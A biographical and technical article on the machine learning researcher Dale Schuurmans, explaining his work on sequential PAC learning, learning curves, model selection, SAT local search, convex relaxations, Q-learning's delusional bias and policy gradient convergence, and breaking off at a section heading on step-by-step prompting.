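# Dale Schuurmans: career and research, from a Toronto PhD to the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind

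## Education, first research posts and Waterloo, up to 2003

Dale Schuurmans is a Canadian computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data. He is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton and a research director at Google DeepMind. According to his profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), he also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

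Schuurmans's early research was mostly about supervised learning and how much data it needs. In supervised learning, a program uses examples paired with correct answers to infer a rule that predicts the answers for new cases. He has also worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes, and on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

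### Alberta and Toronto

Schuurmans earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics (1985) and computing science (1986) and a master's degree (1988) at the University of Alberta, according to the university's *Dale Schuurmans, PhD*. His master's thesis, "Representation and Selection Techniques for Genetic Learning Systems", dealt with programs that keep a population of candidate rules, favour those that do well and recombine them into new ones. (A departmental page, *Dale Schuurmans*, gives "M.Sc. 1998" in its heading but dates the thesis to August 1988.) In 1989 he and Jonathan Schaeffer published a conference paper on the difficulties of representing such rules.

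He then moved to the University of Toronto, where he received a PhD in 1996. His doctoral thesis, *Effective Classification Learning* (Schuurmans, 1996), addressed two ways in which learning theory seemed too pessimistic. The theory required more data than seemed practical and predicted slower progress than experimenters were seeing.

A learner sees random labelled examples, such as patients' records with the correct diagnosis attached, and picks a rule from a known class H. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. No learner is guaranteed to find a good rule every time, because the sample may be unrepresentative. Theorists therefore ask for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule whose error is at most ε.

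To see how many examples this takes, suppose that H is finite and contains the true rule, and that the learner returns any rule that fits all m of its examples. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Keeping that chance down to δ requires

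m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 6.91 and 3.00. Multiplying their sum by 20 gives just over 198, so the learner needs 199 examples. Even if the first 15 examples eliminate every rule but one, a fixed-sample learner still collects all 199.

### Learning when to stop

As an alternative, the thesis proposes a sequential learner, which looks at examples one at a time and decides after each one whether to stop. *Sequential PAC Learning* (Schuurmans and Greiner, 1995) gives several such procedures. One starts from a learner that can make only a limited number of mistakes, and a simplified version of it shows why a sequential learner can need fewer examples.

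The learner can predict each label by majority vote among the rules not yet eliminated, and revise the vote only after a mistake. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with 1,000 rules the learner makes at most nine mistakes and holds at most ten hypotheses in turn. It can therefore allow each hypothesis a failure probability of a tenth of δ, or 0.005. A hypothesis with error above 5 per cent has less than a 0.005 chance of getting 106 fresh examples right in a row, so the learner can safely stop once a hypothesis does so. If it reaches its final hypothesis after 20 examples, it stops after 126 examples instead of 199.

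An unlucky learner could make a mistake just before the end of every run and use more than 1,000 examples, so the gain is in the typical case. Instead of requiring an error-free run, Schuurmans and Greiner used Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which weighs correct predictions against errors as they arrive, so one mistake doesn't erase the evidence for a good hypothesis.

If the distribution of examples is also known, a learner can sometimes guarantee its accuracy with certainty (δ = 0). Suppose there are 1,000 rules of the form "answer yes above k/1,000", and examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true threshold must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Once that gap has shrunk to 0.1, its midpoint is within 0.05 of the true threshold, and the learner can stop. This takes 20 examples on average for a threshold well inside the interval. A fixed-sample learner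 using the same distribution would need about 29, so most of the drop from 199 comes from knowing the distribution, but its accuracy would be guaranteed only with 95 per cent probability.

Schuurmans and Greiner proved that, in the worst case, stopping early reduces the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, possibly with a logarithmic one. In their experiments, however, sequential learners used many times fewer examples than earlier methods, with the same worst-case guarantee and little extra computation. The saving held up when they changed the target rule or the distribution of examples. According to the abstracts collected in the University of Alberta's *Sequential Learning*, the number of examples fell "often by orders of magnitude". The two findings are compatible because the theoretical limit applies to the hardest problems and allows larger savings on ordinary ones.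 Schuurmans and Greiner concluded that PAC learning's reputation for impractical sample sizes might be due more to wasteful learning strategies than to the worst-case guarantee itself.

### Why some learning curves fall faster

The other half of the thesis concerns learning curves, which plot a learner's expected error against t, the number of training examples. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had proved that the best achievable worst-case curve falls in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the data halves the error, a pattern theorists call rational convergence. David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro then ran experiments in which error often fell exponentially, with each extra batch of examples removing the same fraction of the remaining error.

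In *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, Schuurmans (1997) traced the conflict to the older proof's letting the worst case change with the sample size. The effect appears with just two rules, the true one and a rival, that disagree on a fraction γ of examples. The learner cannot tell them apart until it sees an example on which they disagree, and the chance that it sees none among t examples is (1 − γ)^t. If it chooses the rival until then, its expected error after t examples is γ(1 − γ)^t.

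For any fixed γ, that quantity falls exponentially. But if γ can be chosen separately for each t, the worst choice is close to 1/t, which leaves an error of about 0.37/t, or roughly 0.0037 at 100 examples and 0.00037 at 1,000. The worst-case error therefore falls roughly as 1/t, even though the error on each individual problem in the collection falls exponentially.

Schuurmans fixed the problem before letting t grow. For a finite class of rules, any learner that fits its data then converges exponentially, even in the worst case. For a continuous class, such as thresholds anywhere on a line, no learner can converge faster than 1/t for every target and distribution, because some other rule is always closer to the truth than those the data have ruled out. He also found the exact condition that separates the two worst cases for simple chains of concepts, in which each concept contains the one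 before. If some stretch of the chain is dense, roughly meaning that another concept always fits between any two, the worst-case curve is rational. Otherwise a learner can always achieve an exponential curve, even if the chain is infinite.

This matches the split that Cohn and Tesauro observed, though the exponential part can start late. If the closest rival differs on one example in 10,000, a few hundred examples probably won't rule it out. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the later literature, reports theoretical and empirical support for both exponential and power-law curves (1/t is one case of a power law). It also reports curves that are much less regular.

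### Using unlabelled data to catch overfitting

From 1996 to 1998 Schuurmans was a postdoctoral fellow in cognitive science at the University of Pennsylvania and NEC Research. There he began working on model selection, the problem of deciding how complicated a rule to fit. A rule that is too simple misses real structure (underfitting), while one that is too flexible matches the training examples but predicts poorly on others (overfitting). Training error can't be used to choose between rules of different complexity, because it keeps falling as the rules get more flexible.

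His idea, published in 1997 and developed at length by Schuurmans and Southey (2002), in *Metric-Based Methods for Adaptive Model Selection and Regularization*, was to bring in unlabelled data, meaning inputs without answers, which are often plentiful. Unlabelled data cannot show whether a rule is right. They can show how much two rules disagree, and that disagreement works as a distance. For numerical predictions it is

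d(f, g) = (average of (f(x) − g(x))²)^(1/2).

A rule's true error is the same kind of distance, measured from the rule to the truth. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two rules cannot exceed the sum of their true errors. So if two curves both have tiny training errors but lie far apart on the unlabelled inputs, at least one of those training errors is misleading, more likely that of the more flexible curve. The method TRI goes through the fitted curves from simple to complex and picks the last one whose distance from each simpler curve is no more than the sum of the two training errors.

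TRI's choice is guaranteed to have at most three times the lowest true error in the sequence, provided that TRI gets as far as the best curve and that this curve's training error underestimates its true error, as it usually does. If the best curve has a true error of e, any more complex curve with a true error above 3e must be more than 2e away from it. But the more complex curve fits the training data at least as well, so both curves have training errors of at most e. These add up to at most 2e, which is less than the distance between the curves, so the more complex curve fails the test.

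Schuurmans and Southey tested this on polynomials fitted to noisy points. The table gives the error of the chosen polynomial divided by the error of the best one in the sequence, so 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the median and then the worst ratio from 1,000 trials with 30 labelled and 200 unlabelled examples. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the labelled data for testing, while structural risk minimization uses a formula to penalize complexity.

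| True curve | TRI | ADJ | Cross-validation | Structural risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 1.08; 2.18 | 1.14; 2.10 | 1.17; 643 | 1.54; 16 million |
| sin²(2πx) | 3.51; 9.75 | 1.27; 8.35 | 1.16; 124 | 1.03; 1,400 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 8.58; 14.2 | 1.00; 13.6 | 1.01; 45.3 | 1.00; 24.1 |

TRI avoids disastrous errors, but it usually does badly on the smoother curves. With sin²(2πx), polynomials of even degree fit reasonably well, while those of odd degree have a tail that points the wrong way. Successive polynomials therefore lie far apart, and TRI gets stuck at a low even degree. The guarantee's proviso does not hold here. With 20 labelled examples, TRI reached the best polynomial in 73 per cent of trials for the step function but only 4 per cent for the fifth-degree curve.

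The second method, ADJ, fixes most of this. It measures the distance between two curves on the labelled points and on the unlabelled ones. If the unlabelled distance is three times larger, ADJ multiplies the more complex curve's training error by three. It applies the largest such correction to each curve and picks the curve with the lowest corrected error. ADJ has a similar guarantee, but the assumptions behind it held in only 12 to 21 per cent of trials, so the evidence for ADJ is mainly experimental. The experiments used artificial one-dimensional curves, and Schuurmans and Southey called the results anecdotal. Because ADJ works by multiplying the training error, it also cannot penalize a curve whose training error is zero, which is a problem for any model flexible enough to fit its data perfectly.

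TRI needed only a modest amount of unlabelled data. On the step function, its median stayed at 1.08 when the number of unlabelled examples fell from 200 to 50, and serious failures appeared only when there were fewer unlabelled examples than labelled ones. In *Extensions to Metric-Based Model Selection*, Bengio and Chapados (2003) applied the approach to choosing input variables and described its improvements over alternatives, including cross-validation, as often very significant.

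### Waterloo and the AAAI award

Schuurmans joined the University of Waterloo as an assistant professor in 1998 and became an associate professor in 2002. His best-known prize from those years was for "Local Search Characteristics of Incomplete SAT Procedures", written with Finnegan Southey. It was one of four papers to receive the Outstanding Paper Award from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (AAAI, 2000).

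Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A is true or B is false". Local search starts from random values and flips one variable at a time until every clause is satisfied. It can solve large problems but cannot prove that a problem has no solution. By 2000 researchers had many variants of local search that looked nearly identical but performed very differently, and nobody could fully explain why.

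Schuurmans and Southey found that good methods share three measurable traits. Depth is the average number of clauses still unsatisfied during the search, and lower is better. Mobility is how far the search travels in a given number of flips. Coverage is how quickly the search shrinks the largest unexplored region. These requirements conflict, and weak methods tend to fail at least one.

The extended version of *Local search characteristics of incomplete SAT procedures* (Schuurmans and Southey, 2001) illustrated this on a single problem with 100 variables. The early method GSAT had excellent depth, with about 2 clauses unsatisfied on average, but it hardly moved and failed in all 100 runs of 500,000 flips. The later method DLM kept more than 5 clauses unsatisfied, but it travelled almost five times as far per 100 flips and needed about 2,200 flips on average to solve it. Across 2,700 random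 problems and four methods, the method that needed the fewest flips also had the highest mobility 92 per cent of the time and the best depth 74 per cent. Coverage mattered for rarer failures, such as a five-variable problem on which a method with good depth and mobility could circle forever.

These are only correlations, found mostly on random problems of one type, but a designer could use them to diagnose or tune a method without running every search to the end. Schuurmans and Southey also designed their own method around these traits, called "smoothed descent and flood". When it gets stuck, it raises the weight of the unsatisfied clauses until a downward move becomes available. It solved the 100-variable problem in about 1,200 flips, roughly half as many as DLM.

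The *Dale Schuurmans* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists work on reinforcement learning and language models from before he left Waterloo. Papers from 2001 and 2002 approximate value functions, which estimate the total future reward from a given situation. In 2003 he and Fuchun Peng, with colleagues, used language models over short runs of characters to identify who wrote a text. That year he returned to the University of Alberta as a professor.

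## Professor at the University of Alberta from 2003: convex methods and graduate students

When Schuurmans moved to Edmonton in 2003, Alberta was putting public money into machine learning. The Government of Alberta's news story *Alberta universities taking the lead in information science* (November 2003) described the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning (AICML) as recently established. Richard Sutton, co-author of a leading textbook on reinforcement learning, had joined the university's computing science department that August. iCORE, a provincial research funder, announced in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that Sutton's grant was $600,000 a year for five years and that his team would include Schuurmans.

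AICML later became Amii. In March 2017 the federal government committed $125 million over five years to AI research and training, with centres in Montreal, Toronto–Waterloo and Edmonton. Sutton (2017) reported in *AITF Annual Report 2017* that Amii, which then had eleven principal investigators, was to be greatly enlarged to become the Edmonton centre. Amii's profile of Schuurmans lists him as a Fellow, an affiliation he holds alongside his professorship and his job at Google.

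Schuurmans also held a Canada Research Chair in Machine Learning, a federally funded research professorship, which CIFAR dates to 2008–2018. He almost certainly held an earlier term, probably starting when he moved in 2003. The iCORE announcement already describes him as "a CRC chair", his papers from 2004 and 2005 acknowledge the Canada Research Chairs program, and his old Waterloo page links to the program just below the notice of his move.

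### Hidden variables and poor local optima

Until about 2015, much of his work dealt with models with hidden variables, which are quantities that the model depends on but the data do not include. When a program sorts unlabelled points into groups, the hidden variable is each point's group. In a neural network, the hidden variables are the values of the units between the input and the answer. The hidden values are usually easy to work out from a known model, and the model is easy to fit once they are known, but the program starts with neither. Most training methods therefore begin with a guess, improve it step by step and stop when no small change helps.

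The clustering method k-means, for example, can stop at a grouping that is far from the best one. It assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Take four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high. The best grouping puts the two left corners together and the two right corners together, and the squared distances from points to centres then add up to 1. But if the program starts with the two top corners in one group and the two bottom corners in the other, every point is already closest to its own centre, so the program stops there with a total of 16.

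Schuurmans's alternative was convex relaxation, which replaces a hard optimization problem with an easier, convex one. A convex problem has a bowl-shaped objective, and the straight line between any two allowed solutions contains only allowed solutions. Every local optimum is therefore global, so a bad starting guess can't trap the search. But the new problem differs from the original, so even a perfect solution to it only approximates the original answer.

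### Maximum margin clustering

In *Maximum Margin Clustering* (2004), Xu, Neufeld and colleagues applied this to sorting points into two groups. They built on the support vector machine (SVM), which learns from labelled points in two classes. An SVM places the boundary between the classes to maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. In clustering the points have no labels, so Xu and colleagues looked for the labelling that would give an SVM the widest margin.

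Trying every labelling is impractical for all but small numbers of points. Each of N points can be labelled +1 or −1, which gives 2^N labellings. Swapping the two labels throughout leaves the split unchanged, so there are 2^(N−1) distinct splits. That is 512 for 10 points and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 points. A computer that checked a billion splits a second would need about 20 trillion years to check all the splits of 100 points.

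One of these splits puts every point in the same group. The boundary can then be arbitrarily far from the points, so the margin has no upper limit and maximizing it would select this useless split. Separating a single outlier from the other points can also give a wide margin. Xu and colleagues therefore added a balance constraint, which limits the difference in size between the two groups.

Their next step was to replace the list of labels y with the matrix M = yyᵀ. Its entry Mᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼ is 1 if points i and j are in the same group and −1 if they are not. A wide margin corresponds to a low value of

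max over λ of [2 Σᵢ λᵢ − Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼKᵢⱼMᵢⱼ],

where Kᵢⱼ measures how similar two points are, and the λs are weights, between 0 and a fixed limit, that SVM training gives to the points. For any fixed weights the bracket is linear in M, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex. In terms of y, the same expression contains the products yᵢyⱼ and is not convex.

The allowed matrices still do not form a convex set, because the midpoint of two different valid matrices contains zeros and so doesn't describe any grouping. Xu and colleagues needed conditions that they could keep when they relaxed the problem to a convex one. A symmetric matrix M of 1s and −1s describes a grouping exactly when it has ones on its diagonal and is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz is never negative for any vector z. For example, a matrix might put points 1 and 2 together, and points 2 and 3 together,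 but points 1 and 3 apart. With z = (1, −1, 1), zᵀMz is −3, so the condition rules this matrix out.

The relaxation keeps the 1s on the diagonal, the positive semidefinite condition and the balance constraint, but lets the other entries take any value from −1 to 1. The 2004 version also kept some linear consistency constraints. The simpler form appears in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Multi-class Support Vector Machines* (Xu and Schuurmans, 2005), which extended the method to more than two groups. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. The method then finds the list of numbers whose pairwise products best approximate M, and the sign of each number can serve as that point's label.

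To test the method, Xu and colleagues took labelled data, hid the labels and measured how often each clustering method put a point in a group made up mostly of the other class. The table gives the error rates as percentages. Spectral clustering, the best of the other methods, groups points using eigenvectors of a similarity matrix.

| Data | Maximum margin | Spectral clustering | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
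| Two clouds of points | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Circles | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Letters "AI" | 0 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Joined circles | 1 | 24 | 50 |
| Handwritten twos and threes | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Faces of two people | 0 | 16.7 | 24.4 |

If anything, the comparison favoured spectral clustering, because Xu and colleagues chose the similarity measure's width to suit it and used the same width for their own method. But the artificial data sets had only 80 points each.

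The matrix also makes it easy to use a few known labels, since each pair of labelled points fixes one entry of M. With these labels, the method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM on all six data sets in a second experiment. On handwritten twos and threes, the error rate fell from 10.9 to 4.7 per cent.

The main weakness was the amount of computation required, because M has an entry for every pair of points. In *Maximum Margin Clustering Made Practical*, Zhang, Tsang and Kwok (2009) could run the method on at most 100 points on a PC with 3 gigabytes of memory. They went back to local search on the original, non-convex problem. A plain version barely improved on its starting guess, because SVM training pushed most points so far from the boundary that changing a label would greatly increase the loss. Penalizing these overconfident predictions largely fixed this. The new version was about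 10,000 times faster than the convex method on data sets both could handle, and generally more accurate. It still did badly from random starts, so they took the first guess from k-means.

### Convex neural networks

Schuurmans and his students then applied the same idea to neural networks. In *Convex Two-Layer Modeling* (2013), Aslan, Cheng and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer.

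The problem is not convex even with one training example and one hidden unit. If the unit has value φ and its output weight is v, the prediction is vφ. Suppose the right answer is 1. Then v = φ = 1 and v = φ = −1 both give the right answer, but the point halfway between them, v = φ = 0, predicts 0.

The remedy is to describe the network by its prediction b = vφ and by n = φ². Training normally includes a penalty on large weights, here v², which equals b²/n and is convex in b and n together. With many examples and hidden units, n becomes a matrix N with an entry for each pair of examples. Aslan and colleagues made every hidden unit either on or off, with exactly k units on for each example, so Nᵢⱼ counts the units that are on for both example i and example j. They also rewrote the first layer in terms of N, and relaxed N much as Xu and colleagues had relaxed M. The relaxed N must be positive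 semidefinite, with k along the diagonal and no negative entries, but its entries need not be whole numbers.

The convex network had an error of 0.2 per cent on an artificial problem that no straight boundary can solve. The same model trained by local search had an error of 4.2 per cent, and a linear SVM did no better than chance. The convex network also beat the locally trained one on all six real data sets. With 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, its error was 8.8 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for local training and 11.2 per cent for the linear SVM.

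One referee for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Convex Two-Layer Modeling*, wrote in a published review that the approach was "probably only feasible for toy datasets". Aslan and colleagues replied that their algorithm avoided storing the full matrix, and that training times were not much worse than for the other two-layer methods. Their figures give some support to both sides. Training took between 10 and 43 seconds with 200 examples and between 94 and 260 seconds with 400, so doubling the data multiplied the time by 3 to 19. Aslan and colleagues also said that their main aim was to show that successful deep training doesn't have to be non-convex, "despite the prevailing folklore to the contrary".

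This construction could not handle a second hidden layer. A weight u between hidden values φ and θ contributes s = θuφ, so the penalty u² becomes s²/(n₁n₂), where n₁ = φ² and n₂ = θ². Dividing by both n₁ and n₂ makes the penalty nonconvex. In *Convex Deep Learning via Normalized Kernels* (2014), Aslan, Zhang and Schuurmans instead penalized (θu)², which equals s²/n₁ and is convex. They also rescaled each hidden layer's matrix so that its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) were all 0 or 1, then relaxed this constraint to allow any value between 0 and 1. With these changes, the method works for any number of layers.

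The table gives the percentage of errors with 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled examples.

| Data | One-layer SVM | Ordinary network, one hidden layer | Convex, one hidden layer | Convex, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 32.3 | 30.7 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 12.3 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| USPS | 10.3 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| COIL | 14.7 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Letter | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

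These are averages over five repetitions, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise, and with half as much data the extra layer didn't help on MNIST or Letter. A deeper network might do better because it can represent more, or because its training is less likely to get stuck. These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary networks, but convex training has no poor local optima to get stuck in, so the gains from the extra layer point to representation.

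Gradient training of ordinary networks prevailed anyway, mainly because of scale. The convex method used a matrix with an entry for every pair of examples, which means 160,000 entries for 400 examples and a trillion for a million. Gradient descent needs no such matrix because it can adjust a network's weights using a small batch of examples at a time. Aslan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not yet scale as well as the deep learning of the time. The convex experiments also required the test inputs to be present during training, whereas an ordinary trained network can be applied to new inputs straight away.

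Meanwhile, the problem that convexity was meant to solve had become less pressing. Careful initialization and techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had made gradient training far more reliable. It still did not guarantee finding the best network, but a good one was enough in practice. Schuurmans's own publications shifted with the field. ML Anthology's *Schuurmans, Dale*, a list of his papers, includes twelve titles from 2006 to 2014 that contain the word "convex". The word next appears in 2021, in the title of a paper on "non-convex optimization".

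### Award, students and professional service

CIFAR lists a 2005 Distinguished Paper Award from IJCAI, a major AI conference, probably for *Learning Coordination Classifiers* by Guo, Greiner and Schuurmans. They trained a classifier to label examples in pairs and then reconciled the overlapping predictions, which cut the average error of a standard method on 15 data sets from 19 to 16 per cent, even though the examples were independent of one another. (His other paper at that year's conference was about working out what a decision-maker prefers.)

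Schuurmans has supervised more than 50 master's and doctoral students, according to Amii's profile. Several who worked with him on convex methods became professors, according to the University of Alberta's *Research group*. Yuhong Guo (PhD 2007) is a professor at Carleton University and holds a Canada Research Chair. Yaoliang Yu (PhD 2013) is an associate professor at Waterloo. Linli Xu, the first author of the clustering paper, received a PhD from Waterloo in 2007 and became an associate professor at the University of Science and Technology of China.

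Schuurmans and Michael Bowling supervised Martha White (PhD 2014), who taught at Indiana University before returning to Alberta in July 2017 as an assistant professor. She joined the reinforcement learning group as its sixth principal investigator and is now an associate professor.

Schuurmans became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2017. Amii lists him as associate editor in chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* and as a member of the NeurIPS advisory board.

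## Google Brain: reinforcement learning and step-by-step prompting, to 2022

By 2016 Schuurmans was working at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team. He did the work for *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) there while on sabbatical from the University of Alberta, according to a footnote in the paper. He stayed with Google after the sabbatical and kept his professorship. A 2020 paper lists both affiliations, and Amii's profile lists him as a senior staff research scientist at Google, based in Edmonton.

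When AAAI elected him a Fellow in 2017, it credited him with "foundational methods for model selection, on-line learning, unsupervised learning and sequential decision making". In 2021 CIFAR appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chairs, part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, give researchers long-term funding to attract them to Canada and keep them there.

### Training as a game

*Deep Learning Games* returned to the problem behind his convex work, training networks that have poor local optima, but this time without relaxing it. In the one-layer version, one player picks the network's weights. For each training example, an opponent picks a straight line that never rises above the loss curve, and the first player's penalty is the height of that line at the network's output.

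Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² for a single weight w. At w = 0 the opponent's best line is the tangent, 1 − 2w, and the first player can lower its value by raising w. At w = 1 the tangent is flat and neither player can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Schuurmans and Zinkevich proved that the equilibria of a convex one-layer problem are exactly its global minima. For deeper networks without limits on the weights, the equilibria match only the points where the gradient is zero, so an equilibrium can be a poor solution.

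The practical gain was regret matching, a training method from game theory. It favours each option in proportion to how much better that option would have done so far than the choices actually made, and it has no step size to tune. On one-layer problems, two rival methods did no better, even after Schuurmans and Zinkevich tuned their step sizes. On deeper networks, regret matching was competitive and produced networks with fewer non-zero weights.

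An early Google profile describes a second project, which connected supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Both can minimize the same measure of mismatch between a model and a target, but they apply it in opposite directions, so examples with known answers can help estimate a policy's expected reward. (A policy is the rule, often a probability distribution, that a system uses to choose its next action.) Reinforcement learning took up much of his published work from 2017, according to ML Anthology.

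### Delusional bias in Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the total reward to expect from taking each action in each situation, or state, and then acting as well as possible. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. The estimates converge to the right values if the program stores a separate number for every state and action and has enough experience of each. Most practical problems have too many states to store separate numbers, so programs compute the estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The program's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, and the shared parameters limit which policies are possible.

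In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier showed that Q-learning is prone to an error they called delusional bias. The error arises because an update uses the highest estimate in the next state, even if no single setting of the parameters could produce all the choices behind that estimate.

Their first example has four states in a row and two actions. "Advance" moves to the next state, and in state 4 it ends the episode with a reward of 2. "Stop" ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and, one time in ten, leads to state 4 instead of ending the episode. Two parameters, u and v, determine all the estimates. Each cell of the table lists the estimate for stopping, then the one for advancing.

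| State | Formula | Best available policy (u = −2, v = 0.5) | Q-learning's result (u = −0.235, v = 0.279) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v; 0.8u | 0.5; −1.6 | 0.279; −0.188 |
| 2 | 0; 0.8u | 0; −1.6 | 0; −0.188 |
| 3 | 0; −u | 0; 2 | 0; 0.235 |
| 4 | v; −u | 0.5; 2 | 0.279; 0.235 |

Advancing every time would earn 2, but no setting allows this, because advancing from state 2 requires a positive u and advancing from state 3 requires a negative one. The best available policy stops in state 1 and advances if it lands in state 4, earning 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

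Q-learning can't stay at this solution because of the update for advancing from state 2. When u is −2, the estimated value of state 3 is 2, so the update moves its estimate from −1.6 towards 2, which requires raising u. But if u were high enough for the program to advance from state 2, the program would no longer advance from state 3 and couldn't reach the reward of 2. The updates push u in opposite directions until it settles near −0.235. Stopping in state 4 then has the higher estimate, so the policy misses the reward of 2 and earns only 0.3. When Lu and colleagues left out the inconsistent updates, Q-learning found the policy worth 0.5.

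Lu and colleagues constructed a problem in which the same bias causes a program trained to maximize total reward to earn less of it than one trained to maximize only immediate reward.

Their repair stores each estimate with the set of parameter settings that make its choices possible. In the example, the value of 2 for advancing from state 3 holds only if u is negative. Advancing from state 2 needs a positive u, so no setting satisfies both conditions and the method discards that combination. It also keeps several candidate values for each action, since the highest may later prove inconsistent. It finally picks the best surviving candidate at the starting state. Lu and colleagues proved that the method finds the best available policy if the program can store the candidates in a table. They also tested it on small grid worlds with four or five random features. Ordinary methods produced policies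 with a value of zero in 19 of 20 trials, while the repaired version came close to the best possible value.

The repair takes a lot of computation. Combining two lists of candidates can produce as many new ones as the product of their lengths, and the program must check that some parameter setting allows each combination. For a linear model this means solving a set of linear inequalities, which is quick. For a deep network the check is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee praised its quality but thought the algorithm too complex for immediate use on interesting problems.

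It nevertheless shared the conference's best paper award with three other papers (Synced, *NeurIPS 2018 Opens; Best Papers Announced*, 2018). *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) followed with an approach that needs less computation. It penalizes inconsistent estimates instead of ruling them out, and can train several networks side by side in case one goes wrong. Lu and colleagues pointed out that a bigger network cannot entirely remove the bias, because any fixed network has some combinations of choices that it cannot represent. They left it to larger experiments to establish how often real problems depend on such combinations, and so how much the bias matters in practice.

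### Why policy gradient can be slow

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. In 2020 Schuurmans worked on their theory with Jincheng Mei, an intern at Google Brain from the University of Alberta, and others. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied policies that give each action a a score θ(a) and choose it with probability

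π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. This formula is called the softmax. For a single decision with rewards r, the gradient for action a's score is

π(a)(r(a) − Σπr),

where Σπr is the policy's expected reward. An action's score therefore rises if its reward is above average, but the rise is in proportion to how often the policy already chooses it.

A policy could have two actions to choose from, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and choose the better one only 1 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901, and the gradient for the better action is 0.01 × (1 − 0.901), or about 0.001. At a step size of 0.4, which Mei and colleagues used for the single-decision case, the policy needs about 1,350 steps before it chooses the better action half the time. Starting from 10 per cent, it needs about 170.

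Researchers already knew that the method eventually reaches the best policy, but not how fast. Mei and colleagues found the rate by comparing the gradient with the shortfall, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible one. They proved that the gradient's length is at least the shortfall multiplied by the best action's probability. Each step gains at least a fifth of the squared gradient. So if c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training, a shortfall of δ shrinks by at least c²δ²/5 per step. It follows that after t steps

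shortfall ≤ 5/(c²t).

Doubling the number of steps halves this bound. Mei and colleagues also proved that, once t is large enough, the shortfall shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, so only the constant in the bound can be improved. If all K actions start with equal probability, c is at least 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t.

A bad starting policy makes c small, and c can also fall during training. In one experiment, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy began by choosing the worst one 94 per cent of the time. When the best action started at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. After the swap, the second-best action's gradient was at first more than four times the best action's (0.038 against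 0.0085). The second-best action soon had most of the probability, and the best action's reward was then only 0.1 above the average.

The 1/t result also holds for problems with many states, provided training starts in every state with some probability. But the constant can then be enormous. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), on some problems the method needs exponentially many steps or more just to bring the shortfall below a fixed level.

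A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially, but it is now measured against the best policy under the changed objective. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and a bonus weight of 0.1, that policy chooses the better action only 73 per cent of the time. They suggested using the bonus at first and then switching it off, though it isn't obvious when to switch.

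All of this assumes the exact gradient, whereas a real program has to estimate it from the actions it tries. Mei, Schuurmans and colleagues studied that case in 2021. Their abstract describes an unavoidable trade-off for a program that learns only from its own samples. Either the program is guaranteed to reach the best policy, but at a rate no faster than 1/t, or it learns faster but may never reach that policy. A fast method may commit to an action after a few lucky rewards and stop trying the others. Running several copies in parallel makes it likely that at least one does well.

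### Step-by-step prompting

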